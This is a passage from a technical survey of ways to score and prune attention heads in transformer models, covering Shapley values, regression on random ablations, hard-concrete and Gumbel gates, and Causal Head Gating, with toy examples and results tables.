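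Truncation saves model runs by stopping partway through each random removal order. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the filters of image networks by removing them in random order from the intact network. When performance fell below a threshold, they stopped and gave every remaining filter a contribution of zero for that order. Held and Yang instead stop once fewer than half of the heads remain, regardless of accuracy. They do not specify whether the remaining heads count as zero or are left out of the average.

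That choice changes the size of the scores but not the expected ranking. Every head is equally likely to be among the leftovers, so counting zeros shrinks all the expected scores by the same factor of about two.

Efficiency fails under both treatments because the scores no longer account for the performance that the last half of the heads provides. The other three axioms still hold if the cut-off is a fixed number of heads. If the cut-off is a performance threshold, linearity also fails because the stopping point depends on the measure.

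Truncation undervalues backups, which matters more for a ranking. Removing A does damage only if B has already been removed, which is less likely early in an order. If sampling stops after the first three of the five removals, A and B average 1 instead of 2, while C, D and E keep their scores, so A ties with C instead of scoring twice as much. In a large model, if sampling stops after half the heads are removed, three heads that can all replace one another would keep only a quarter of their credit.

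The other saving comes from stopping early for heads whose scores are already clear enough, an idea from the study of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler has to decide which slot machines are worth more plays. Held and Yang use a bound on the gap between the sampled average μ̂ and the true value μ:

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ σ √(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3/δ)/t

Here t is the number of samples, σ their standard deviation, R the range of possible contributions and δ the accepted chance of error. Held and Yang set R = 1 and δ = 0.1, and stop sampling a head once the bound shows whether its value is positive or negative. With these settings, the last term is 10.2/t, so a head with a value of one percentage point of accuracy needs more than 1,000 samples even if its contributions are very consistent.

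This rule works well for finding harmful heads but less well for ranking helpful ones, because sampling stops once the sign of a head's score is clear, even if its size is not. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 most important filters, so they kept sampling only those whose confidence interval contained the current 100th-highest score. In a network with 2,976 filters, this took about a tenth as many samples as plain sampling, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same rule for neurons.

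### Averaging over broken models

The main objection to Shapley values is that most of the sampled sets leave models nobody would run. When a head's turn comes in a random ordering of a model's n heads, the number already removed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. About half of the comparisons therefore use models missing more than half of their heads. Michel and colleagues could remove 40% of BERT's heads before accuracy dropped noticeably, but they removed the least important ones first. A head's behaviour in a model missing 100 random heads may be a poor guide to its role in the intact model.

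The reply is that a score must test damaged models to detect backup heads, which can look just like irrelevant heads in the intact model. Ghorbani and Zou add that contributions are close to zero in a network that no longer works, so they barely distort the average.

This justifies testing damaged models but not the particular weights in the Shapley formula. The average effect of removing head h depends on the probability p that each of the other heads is missing. Setting p = 0 gives the single-head ablation effect. Setting p = 0.5 weights every set of missing heads equally, which gives the Banzhaf value. Averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. In the toy model, A's average effect at a given p is 4p.

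| Head | Removed alone | p = 0.02 | p = 0.2 | Truncated at half | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.66 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Someone who plans to remove a fifth of the heads has more reason to use p = 0.2 than the Shapley value. The scores then no longer sum to 6.5, but ranking the heads doesn't require that. Using p = 0.2 still doesn't match pruning exactly, because pruning removes the lowest-scoring fifth of the heads rather than a random fifth.

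### Pruning a multilingual model

Held and Yang (2022) ran the fullest early test of Shapley values on attention heads. Multilingual models tend to get worse at each language as they learn more languages. Held and Yang suspected that this happens because some heads specialise in patterns of particular languages and add noise in the others, rather than because of limited capacity, which was the usual explanation. If so, removing those heads should improve accuracy without further training.

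Held and Yang used XLM-R Base, which has 144 heads, and trained it further on English data only. The main task was XNLI, which tests in 15 languages whether one sentence follows from another. For each language, the value of a set of heads was the model's accuracy on 512 development examples. They then removed every head whose Shapley value was negative with sufficient confidence, between 4 and 9 heads. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads either at random or by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.

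| Language | Intact accuracy | Random | Gradient | Shapley | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 4 |
| French | 77.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 5 |
| Greek | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 4 |
| Chinese | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 9 |
| Swahili | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 5 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 5.7 |

Shapley pruning raised accuracy in all 15 languages, significantly in 12 of them. Removing heads at random lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average, so the gains did not come simply from having fewer heads. Pruning by the gradient score did nearly as well in some languages and matched the largest gain, in Chinese.

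On a second task, labelling parts of speech in 13 languages, only six languages had any heads to remove. For Chinese, removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads instead raised it to 55.3%, while pruning by gradient lowered it to 48.9%.

The Shapley values correlated strongly between all the languages except Swahili, the language with the least text in XLM-R's original training data. One head in layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. Held and Yang could not tell whether Swahili differed because of the language itself or because it had less training data.

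Their evidence that harmful heads exist is stronger than their evidence that the harm is specific to a language. When they removed the four heads that were harmful in English from the model for every language, the average gain on XNLI was 1.6 points, the same as when they chose heads separately for each language. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from removing heads that hurt nearly all the languages.

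Held and Yang also treat a negative value as a reliable sign that removing the head will improve performance, but the axioms do not guarantee this. A head could hurt performance when other heads are missing and still help in the intact model. Its average could then be negative even though removing it would be a mistake. Truncating at half makes this less likely, and the accuracy gains on separate test data support the pruning rule better than the axioms do.

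Held and Yang also drew a pruning curve for XNLI. Averaged over all levels of pruning, accuracy with their truncated scores was 0.6 points higher than with the gradient score and 5.8 points higher than with random order. The largest lead over the gradient score was 12.2 points, with 44% of the heads left. Since the average lead was only 0.6, the gradient score must have been level or ahead over much of the rest of the curve. It was ahead after more than 80% of the heads had been removed, but by then neither pruned model did much better than chance.

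The truncated scores also beat Shapley values from plain sampling, by 1.6 points on average. This fits the view that badly damaged models are a poor guide to a head's importance, although plain sampling may simply have left more noise in the scores. The computation took several days on one GPU and about 100 times as many arithmetic operations as the gradient score. For pruning alone, 0.6 points is a small gain for that much computation. A better reason to use the method is that its signed scores found heads worth removing.

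Fekete and Bjerva later applied the same method to BERT and RoBERTa on 67 English grammatical constructions in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024). Removing the ten highest-valued heads (7% of the total) considerably lowered accuracy on many constructions.

### Removing random groups and fitting a regression

An approach that takes less computation is to remove random groups of heads and use regression to estimate how much each head's removal contributed to the damage. Bair and colleagues do this in three steps.

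1. Draw m random groups, each with about 1% to 5% of the heads, so that every head appears in roughly the same number of groups.
2. Zero the outputs of each group in turn and record the accuracy yᵢ on about 100 examples of the task.
3. Choose an intercept β₀ and a coefficient xⱼ for each head j to minimise

(1/2m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Φᵢⱼ is 1 if run i removed head j and 0 otherwise. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative coefficients are the important ones.

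The method assumes that only a few heads matter for the task and that their effects roughly add up. Under these assumptions, compressed sensing theory implies that the number of runs needed grows with k log(N/k), where N is the number of heads and k is the number that matter. The groups of removed heads must be small because removing too many ruins the model and hides each head's contribution.

Bair and colleagues compared this with two search methods in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. One ranks the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. The other removes the head whose removal does the most damage, tests all the remaining heads again, and repeats until it has removed five. The table gives the change in score, in points, after removing the five heads each method found, with the number of runs in brackets.

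| Task | Repeated search | Single removals | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −55.4 (5,120) | −47.9 (1,024) | −48.4 (100) |
| Programming (MBPP) | −20.0 (5,120) | −17.0 (1,024) | −16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | −87.5 (5,120) | −59.9 (1,024) | −85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | −59.3 (5,120) | −43.4 (1,024) | −34.5 (100) |

On three of the tasks, the regression found heads about as damaging as those found by single removals, or more so, with far fewer runs. But these run counts exclude the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 groups at three group sizes each. If every combination uses new groups, that takes 1,800 runs, more than removing each of this model's heads once. The regression therefore saves runs only if good settings are already known or the model is larger.

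The individual scores are also rough. On GSM8K, 100 runs that each remove 2% of the heads remove any given head about twice. Measured against the single-removal ranking, the regression recovered on average only a third of the top five heads with 100 runs and just over half with 300. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads account for most of the damage on this task, so the rest of the top five is mostly noise under either method. Earlier work had found the same two heads attending to the first and second numbers in an arithmetic problem, which is good independent evidence that they matter.

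Removing heads in groups this small can hardly reveal backups. If the groups are random, a head's unpenalized coefficient estimates its average effect when a fraction p of the other heads is missing. At p = 0.02, heads A and B would score 0.08 each, which the penalty could easily shrink to zero. Any particular pair of heads has only about a 4% chance of being removed together at least once in 100 runs. The method is therefore a fast approximation to single-head ablation, not to the Shapley value.

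Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, model the interactions instead. They fit a set of decision trees to the results of random removals, extract the most important individual and joint effects, and can then calculate Shapley and Banzhaf values from them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this let them prune more heads than a Lasso fit did on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Modeling interactions takes more runs, however. In a comparison by Bair and colleagues on GSM8K, removing the five heads chosen by *ProxySPEX* lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, after 500 runs on just three layers. Removing the five chosen by the simple regression lowered it by 41.1 points, after 300 runs on the whole model. Interactions evidently matter little for finding a few indispensable heads, but this test would not show whether either method had missed a backup head.

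Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, used the regression to decide which keys and values one AI agent should pass to another. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-4B, and the sender computed the keys and values while reading a question. In each of 200 runs, they removed a random group of about 5% of the sender's 1,152 heads. Four heads share each set of keys and values, so Chen and colleagues ranked each of the 288 sets by the sum of its four heads' coefficients.

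When the receiver could also read the question, passing on the 50 top-ranked sets gave 87.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 60.5% for 50 random sets. With only ten sets, the ranking made almost no difference (88.3% against 88.4%). Chen and colleagues warn that 200 measurements are few for 1,152 coefficients, and that many coefficients are at or near zero, so tie-breaking can determine which sets are kept. They also scored heads by removing their outputs, but tested the ranking by deleting keys and values. The result at 50 sets shows that the ranking contains useful information, but it is weak evidence about the importance of individual heads.

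### Scores that share the name but not the game

A head's Shapley value depends on how the value of a set of heads is defined, and some Shapley-based scores do not measure the model's performance. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict from attention patterns whether a model's answer is correct, then ranks heads by their Shapley-based contributions to the classifier's output. A head can score highly because its attention pattern predicts correct answers, even if the model does not need the head. The paper checks the ranking by zeroing heads, which is the right way to test whether the model needs them.

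Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, moves further from the original idea by basing the value of a set of heads on where they attend. He records the position each head attends to most across 500 mathematics problems. The set's value is the joint entropy of these records, which measures how much they vary from problem to problem. A head that attends to unpredictable positions therefore gets a high score whether or not the model uses the information from those positions.

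Bouchaffra limits the calculation to single heads and pairs within a layer:

φᵢ = Hᵢ + ½ Σⱼ I(i; j)

Hᵢ is the entropy of head i, and I(i; j) is the mutual information between heads i and j, or how much one record reveals about the other. The plus sign is a mistake. The joint entropy of two heads is Hᵢ + Hⱼ − I(i; j), so the information they share should lower their scores. For example, two identical heads with entropy H have a joint entropy of H, so the Shapley value of each is H/2. Bouchaffra's formula gives each of them 1.5H, which raises their scores for being duplicates instead of splitting the credit between them.

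The entropy estimates also have a problem. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads has a mutual information of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. This is the highest value the estimate can reach, and any two heads whose records are different for every problem will reach it, even if they are unrelated. Bouchaffra interprets the values as uniform redundancy, but they are almost inevitable with longer texts and only 500 of them.

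Pruning by this score worked better than random pruning at higher rates. With 20% of GPT-2's heads removed, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning. Below about 12%, random pruning was sometimes better. Bouchaffra compared the score only with random pruning, so the benefit could come entirely from the entropy of the individual heads rather than from the game theory.

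## Learned gates with a penalty on the number of heads kept

Learned gates let researchers search directly for one small set of heads that can perform the task, without the averaging behind Shapley values. They attach a gate to every head, add a fixed penalty for each nonzero gate, and use gradient descent to find the heads whose contribution outweighs the penalty. This takes one training run instead of thousands of head removals. But a head left out of the set isn't necessarily useless, because the set may already include an equally good substitute.

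### Why a count of heads cannot be trained directly

The goal is to choose gates that minimise

L(ξ) + λ × (number of gates that are not zero)

The count is called the L0 norm, and λ is the penalty for each head kept. Gradient descent cannot minimise this sum, because the count has no useful slope. Lowering a gate from 1 to 0.01 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops by 1 only when the gate reaches exactly 0. Real models also have too many heads to try every combination.

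A penalty on the size of each gate would provide a gradient, but it would also weaken useful heads. In the toy model, head D would then contribute 2(1 − ξ)² + λξ to the objective, which is lowest at ξ = 1 − λ/4. With λ = 1, D's gate would settle at 0.75, although the model does best with D at full strength. A penalty on the number of heads kept is the same at 0.75 as at 1, so it doesn't push D's gate below 1.

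In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved the problem by making the gates random. If each gate is open with some probability, the expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which is easy to differentiate. The loss is harder to differentiate because each sampled gate is either 0 or 1, and a slight change in its probability usually leaves the sample unchanged, so no gradient passes back through the sampling step. Methods that estimate the gradient from many samples are very noisy. A smooth random gate with values between 0 and 1 does pass a gradient back, but it never reaches exactly 0, so it never removes a head.

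### Building the hard-concrete gate

The hard-concrete gate of Louizos and colleagues can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still has a gradient. Each head has one trainable number, log α, which controls how far its gate tends to open. Sampling the gate takes four steps.

1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the draws bunch up near the two ends.
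3. Stretch s to the wider range from γ to ζ, where γ is below 0 and ζ is above 1: s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1: ξ = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. With log α = 0, four draws give the following results.

| u | s | Stretched | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
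| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on log α. For a given u, the gate is a deterministic function of log α, so backpropagation can compute its slope. Clipped draws have a slope of 0, but the unclipped draws supply enough gradient for training.

The penalty needs the probability that a gate is not zero, and this has an exact formula. The gate is 0 when the stretched value is 0 or less, which happens when s/(1 − s) is at most −γ/ζ. Working back to u gives

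P(ξ ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

With log α = 0, the probability that the gate is non-zero is sigmoid(−(2/3) × log(0.1/1.1)) = sigmoid(1.60), or about 0.83. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17% by symmetry, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%. It is non-zero in 99% of draws when log α is 3 and in 20% when log α is −3.

Training then minimises

E[L(ξ)] + λ Σₕ P(ξₕ ≠ 0)

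where E is the average over draws of the gates. In practice, each training step uses a fresh draw instead of the full average.

### The price of a head

The weight λ is the minimum rise in loss that a head must prevent to be kept. The five-head toy model illustrates this with gates that are either 0 or 1.

| Price λ | Heads kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | C, D and one of A and B | 0.5 |
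| Between 1 and 2 | D and one of A and B | 1.5 |
| Between 2 and 4 | One of A and B | 3.5 |
| Above 4 | None | 7.5 |

Head E's gate is closed at every value of λ, because closing it lowers both the loss and the penalty. The gates for heads A and B are never both open, since opening the second adds λ to the penalty without lowering the loss.

Which of the two heads is kept depends on chance. Suppose their gates are random switches that are open with probabilities a and b, and λ = 0.4. The expected loss, including the penalty, is 4(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.4(a + b). At a = b = 0.9 the slopes in a and b are both zero, so training could in principle stall there. But if b falls slightly below 0.9, A becomes more valuable and a rises. That makes B less valuable, so b falls further, until A is always open and B always closed. If a falls first instead, B is the head that is kept.

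Learned gates select a set of heads that is good enough at a given penalty λ per head, but they do not rank the heads inside or outside that set. Ranking heads by the penalty at which each one drops out can mislead. In the toy model, it puts the survivor of A and B first, then D, then C, but leaves the other of the two near the bottom with E. In other cases the order isn't well defined, because a head can drop out and then return as λ rises. Suppose head 1 lowers the loss by 3, while heads 2 and 3 lower it by 5 together but do nothing separately, and head 1 adds nothing once both are kept. At λ = 1 the best choice is heads 2 and 3, but at λ = 2.5 it is head 1 alone.

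### The 2019 pruning experiment

Voita and colleagues added a hard-concrete gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in a fully trained English–Russian translation model. They then continued training with the penalty, using several values of λ to get models with different numbers of heads. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of closed encoder heads.

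The result mentioned earlier, 38 of the 48 heads removed for a loss of 0.15 BLEU, came from the harder of the researchers' two datasets. On the other, which consists of film subtitles, they removed 44 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, although the objective doesn't reward a fully open gate over a half-open one. The researchers attribute this to the noise in the gates, which makes intermediate values unreliable for the rest of the network.

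The heads whose gates closed last had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, and were largely the ones that had already scored high on confidence and relevance. The encoder trained on subtitles still had a head for every role that Voita and colleagues had identified when 17 heads were left.

They also put gates on all 144 heads of the model, including those in the decoder, and compared each pruned model with a model of the same architecture trained from scratch.

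| Heads left | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better at every size than models trained from scratch with the same number of heads, so a small set of heads benefits from having been part of a larger model. The gates on the encoder's self-attention heads closed first, and the gates on the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder stayed open longest, as expected, because the decoder needs access to the source sentence to translate it.

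*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) applied the same gates to a model that summarises news articles. Removing any one head made no significant difference to summary quality, except for a head trained to copy words from the article. With λ = 1 the gates closed only 2 of 64 heads, and with λ = 3 they closed 34, with hardly any loss of quality. All the heads that attend to a fixed relative position survived, and they made up almost half of the heads left. Nearly all 64 heads would have seemed dispensable under single-head ablation, whereas the gates at least divided them into two groups.

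### What changes when the weights train too

In these experiments, gradient descent adjusted the model's weights along with the gates, so a closed gate means only that a retrained model can do without the head.

As a gate starts to close, the loss rises a little, and training adjusts the remaining heads to compensate. Closing the gate fully then raises the loss by less. Suppose that in the toy model D could learn to do most of C's work, so that losing C raised the loss by 0.2 instead of 1. At λ = 0.3, C's gate would then close, whereas it would stay open if the weights were fixed. Voita and colleagues saw signs of this in their smallest models, where heads that had attended only to neighbouring words began to track syntax as well.

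Training the weights and gates together is useful for making a smaller model. Li and colleagues found that, at almost every size, methods that do this kept performance higher than methods that prune a finished model. It is a serious flaw, though, for anyone who wants to know what the original model's heads were doing.

Training the weights also makes the number of surviving heads depend on the training schedule. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling*, pruned a 128-head model whose heads also replace the feed-forward layers.

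| Price λ | Heads closed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23.24 |
| 0.01 | 17.2% | 23.45 |
| 0.015 | 32.8% | 24.07 |
| 0.02 | 43.8% | 24.85 |

These percentages hold only because Shim and colleagues stopped training the gates after 16,000 of 80,000 steps. When they kept training them, more and more gates closed. They also started with each gate 88% likely to be open and raised λ gradually from zero, because closing many gates at the start destroyed structure the model had already learned. So the share of heads that survive at a given λ depends partly on the training schedule.

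The size of the penalty matters just as much when comparing models. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) trained gates on GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B, general language models that can translate when prompted to. With λ = 0.01, the gates closed only about 10% of the heads. Sia and colleagues contrast this with the highly prunable translation models of earlier work and suggest that the training data, architecture or training objective could explain the difference. But a larger penalty would presumably have closed more heads, so the 10% here is not directly comparable to the 79% in Voita's encoder. Sia and colleagues call the question of how far a model can be pruned slightly ill-formed, because the answer depends on the pruning technique.

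### Choosing exactly k heads

Adjusting the penalty weight λ is an awkward way to get a particular number of heads. When Li and colleagues applied Voita's method to BERT, raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of surviving heads from 30 to 11. The number also fluctuated as λ rose instead of falling steadily, and no value of λ, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144 heads.

Some of these jumps would occur even with perfect training. If two heads lower the loss by 5 together but neither lowers it alone, the best choice is to keep both up to a per-head penalty of λ = 2.5 and remove both above it, never to keep just one.

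Li and colleagues therefore fix the number of heads to keep, K, in advance. Each head has a trainable weight wₕ, and K heads are chosen at each training step as follows.

1. Add random noise to every weight: rₕ = wₕ − log(−log uₕ), where uₕ is a fresh draw between 0 and 1. This noise follows the Gumbel distribution. Picking the largest rₕ then selects each head with probability proportional to exp(wₕ).
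2. Picking the largest value has no useful slope, so replace it with a softmax of rₕ/τ. At a low temperature τ, the softmax gives almost all its weight to the largest value.
3. Lower each head's rₕ by an amount that depends on how much weight it has just received, by adding log(1 − gₕ), where gₕ is that weight. This keeps a head from winning twice.
4. Repeat until there have been K rounds, and add up each head's weights. The sum is its gate.

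For three heads with r = 2, 1 and 0, and K = 2, the gates at τ = 1 are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26, which is hardly a selection. At τ = 0.2 they are 0.99, 1.00 and 0.01. The gates add up to 2 in both cases. Li and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, so that training can cover many sets of heads before settling on one. In one run with K = 12, the chosen set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, whereas it never settled when the temperature was not lowered.

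When its weights were trained along with the gates, BERT could judge whether one sentence follows from another with only 12 of its 144 heads, losing 5.5 points of accuracy. A translation model kept 4 of its 72 heads and lost 4.22 BLEU. The results with frozen weights are more informative about the original heads. With 24 heads left, BERT's accuracy stayed above 70% when the gates selected the heads, but fell below 50% when they were selected by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. The translation model scored more than 20 BLEU with the heads selected by the gates and about 0 with those selected by the gradient score. This is good evidence that searching for a set of heads works better than adding up individual scores when most heads must be removed.

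Fixing K has its own drawback, because the method must keep K heads even when fewer would do as well. The best four heads in the toy model are A, B, C and D, but the fourth adds nothing, and any penalty above zero for each head kept would have excluded it. The weights wₕ also rank the heads poorly, because training only has to separate the chosen K from the rest and does little to order the heads within either group.

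*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of selection to choose which heads of a frozen model to strengthen or weaken, rather than which to remove. The aim is to defend the model against prompts that try to get around its safety training.

### Causal Head Gating

Nam and colleagues designed Causal Head Gating to study a model without changing it. They freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, one per head, on next-token prediction over a set of task examples. Each gate is the sigmoid of a trainable number, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. Training the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The method doesn't require matched prompts, so it also works on long mathematical solutions.

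With frozen weights, a gate's final value can still be misleading. If a head has no effect on the task, the loss exerts no pull on its gate, which may stay near 1 simply because it started there. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates under two opposite pressures, using the objective

(negative log-probability of the correct text) − λ Σₕ σ⁻¹(ξₕ)

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that the pressure stays weak compared with the loss. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. This is a steady push on every gate and not a count of open ones, so it isn't an L0 penalty, although the negative fit also looks for a small set.

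The procedure first fits the gates at λ = 0. It then runs two separate fits from that result, one with positive λ to get the gates G⁺ and one with negative λ to get G⁻. Comparing G⁺ and G⁻ gives three scores for each head.

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close, an interfering head closes even under pressure to open, and an irrelevant head goes whichever way it is pushed. The irrelevance formula in the paper's running text swaps G⁺ and G⁻, which would give a clearly irrelevant head a score of 0, so the table's version must be the intended one.

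In the toy model, with a weak push, C and D would count as facilitating and E as interfering. The push towards 0 would close either A or B, so one would count as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, though another run could swap these labels. "Irrelevant" therefore covers both heads that do nothing and heads whose backup happened to stay open.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, using four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the syntax and common-sense questions, nearly two thirds of the heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating. On mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to mathematical reasoning being more complex, which in these examples also includes reading English and writing out formulas.

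Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used the method with λ = ±0.1 to find heads behind confident mistakes, but they swapped two of Nam and colleagues' labels. They call a head "interfering" if it closes under pressure to close and stays open under pressure to open, whereas Nam and colleagues call such a head irrelevant. They call a head "irrelevant" if it stays closed in both fits, whereas Nam and colleagues call it interfering. The swap hardly affects Ren and colleagues' own method, which treats both groups as non-facilitating, but counts of interfering heads from the two papers cannot be compared.

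### Checks against ablation and mediation

To test the labels, Nam and colleagues started from the gates G⁺ and took the 50 heads with the highest score for each role. They added these heads to a set one at a time and compared the model's log-probability for the right answer with the set's gates at 0 and at 1. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads left it about the same, and removing interfering heads raised it until no truly interfering heads were left.

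This agrees with the labels, but the test is fairly easy to pass. It removes the heads in nearly the same setting where the method scored them, with the other interfering heads already turned down. It doesn't show what removing one of these heads would do to the intact model, where a backup head with an open gate could take over for a facilitating head.

The second check used causal mediation analysis, which copies a head's output from one prompt into another and measures how much the answer changes. Nam and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of this kind on the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model. In one, the model works out a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite, from ten examples. To find the heads that carry information about the task, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, then restored one head's normal output at a time. The other study looked for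 heads that follow abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB.

Because heads' roles vary from run to run, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates 10 times for each word task and 20 times for each pattern, and took each head's highest facilitation score. The heads that mediation had identified scored much higher than the rest on both kinds of task (p < 10⁻⁸ and p < 10⁻¹⁵). Many other heads also scored high, which Nam and colleagues expected because they regard mediation as precise but likely to miss heads, and gates as sensitive but less precise. The check therefore supports the claim that gates find heads already known to matter, but it provides little evidence that the many other heads they pick out are important.

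They also trained single sets of gates to keep the model good at tasks given as an instruction while making it bad at the same tasks given as examples, or the reverse. They trained these gates on five of the word tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the test task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates trained to preserve performance with examples lowered that accuracy only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates trained to preserve performance with instructions reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. Across the six tasks, performance with the retained format stayed high in three cases for instructions and four for examples, so the heads for the two skills seem partly separable.

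### Ten runs, ten sets of heads

For scoring heads, the most important result is how much the gates vary between runs. The ranges below cover the four models, each fitted ten times per task. A head counts as helpful in a run if its facilitation score is at least 0.5, and as harmful if its interference score is at least 0.5.

| Task | Helpful in all ten runs | Helpful in at least one | Harmful in at least one |
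|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 13.8–47.2% |

In each model, at most 1.3% of heads were harmful in every run. On syntax in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were helpful at least once and 57.2% were harmful at least once. These shares add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads must have received both labels, nearly always in different runs. For these heads, a facilitation score from a single fit is very weak evidence of whether the head helps or harms.

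The labels are not random, though. On syntax, about 25.6% of heads were facilitating in a typical run. If each run had picked that share independently at random, about 95% of heads would have been picked at least once in ten runs, and about one in a million every time. The actual figures were about 70% and 1%, which suggests a small stable core, a large group of heads that can replace one another, and a remainder that the task rarely or never needs.

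In the toy model, C and D would likewise be facilitating in every run, A and B in about half of the runs each, and E in none. The share of runs in which a head is facilitating is therefore a more useful score than the gate from any one run. But it measures how hard the head is to replace, not how much damage its loss would do, so C and D would tie at 100% even though losing D does twice as much damage.

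Incomplete training could also cause part of the variation, since two runs might stop at different points on the way to the same set. Nam and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap, which is plausible given how much redundancy other methods have found. Their removal test also agrees with the labels, which supports this interpretation.

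They report 54 correlations between the models' head scores, one for each combination of six pairs of models, three tasks and three scores. The correlations average 99.2% and never fall below 94.9%. Models of different sizes have different numbers of heads, so there is no natural way to match head 5 of one with head 5 of another. The correlations instead appear to compare the overall distributions of scores, such as the share of heads below each value. Curves of that kind all climb from 0 to 1, so they correlate strongly almost regardless of their details. The result suggests that the models have similar proportions of facilitating heads, but it doesn't show whether the same heads are facilitating.

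### Straight-through gates

A simpler way to train a gate is with a straight-through estimator, which makes the gate exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass but treats it as smooth in the backward pass. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) did this with frozen model weights in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. Each head has a trainable number α, and its gate is 1 if sigmoid(α) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the sigmoid's slope instead.

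Louizos and colleagues rejected the straight-through estimator because its gradients are biased. The bias may matter little in practice. A straight-through version of Li and colleagues' method did about as well as the smooth version until fewer than a sixth of the heads were left.

A more specific weakness is how it handles backups. If the gates on A and B are both fully open, the loss has no slope with respect to either, so only the penalty acts on them. Starting from the same value, they would drift down together and close at the same step, and the loss would jump by 4. The gradient would then push both open again. Small differences between real heads would break the tie sooner or later, but hard-concrete gates avoid the problem because their noise keeps partly closing one of the two, so training takes the effect into account.

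Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also replaced the fixed price with a budget. They minimise

max(0, L_gated − L_intact − log r) + λ Σₕ sigmoid(αₕ)

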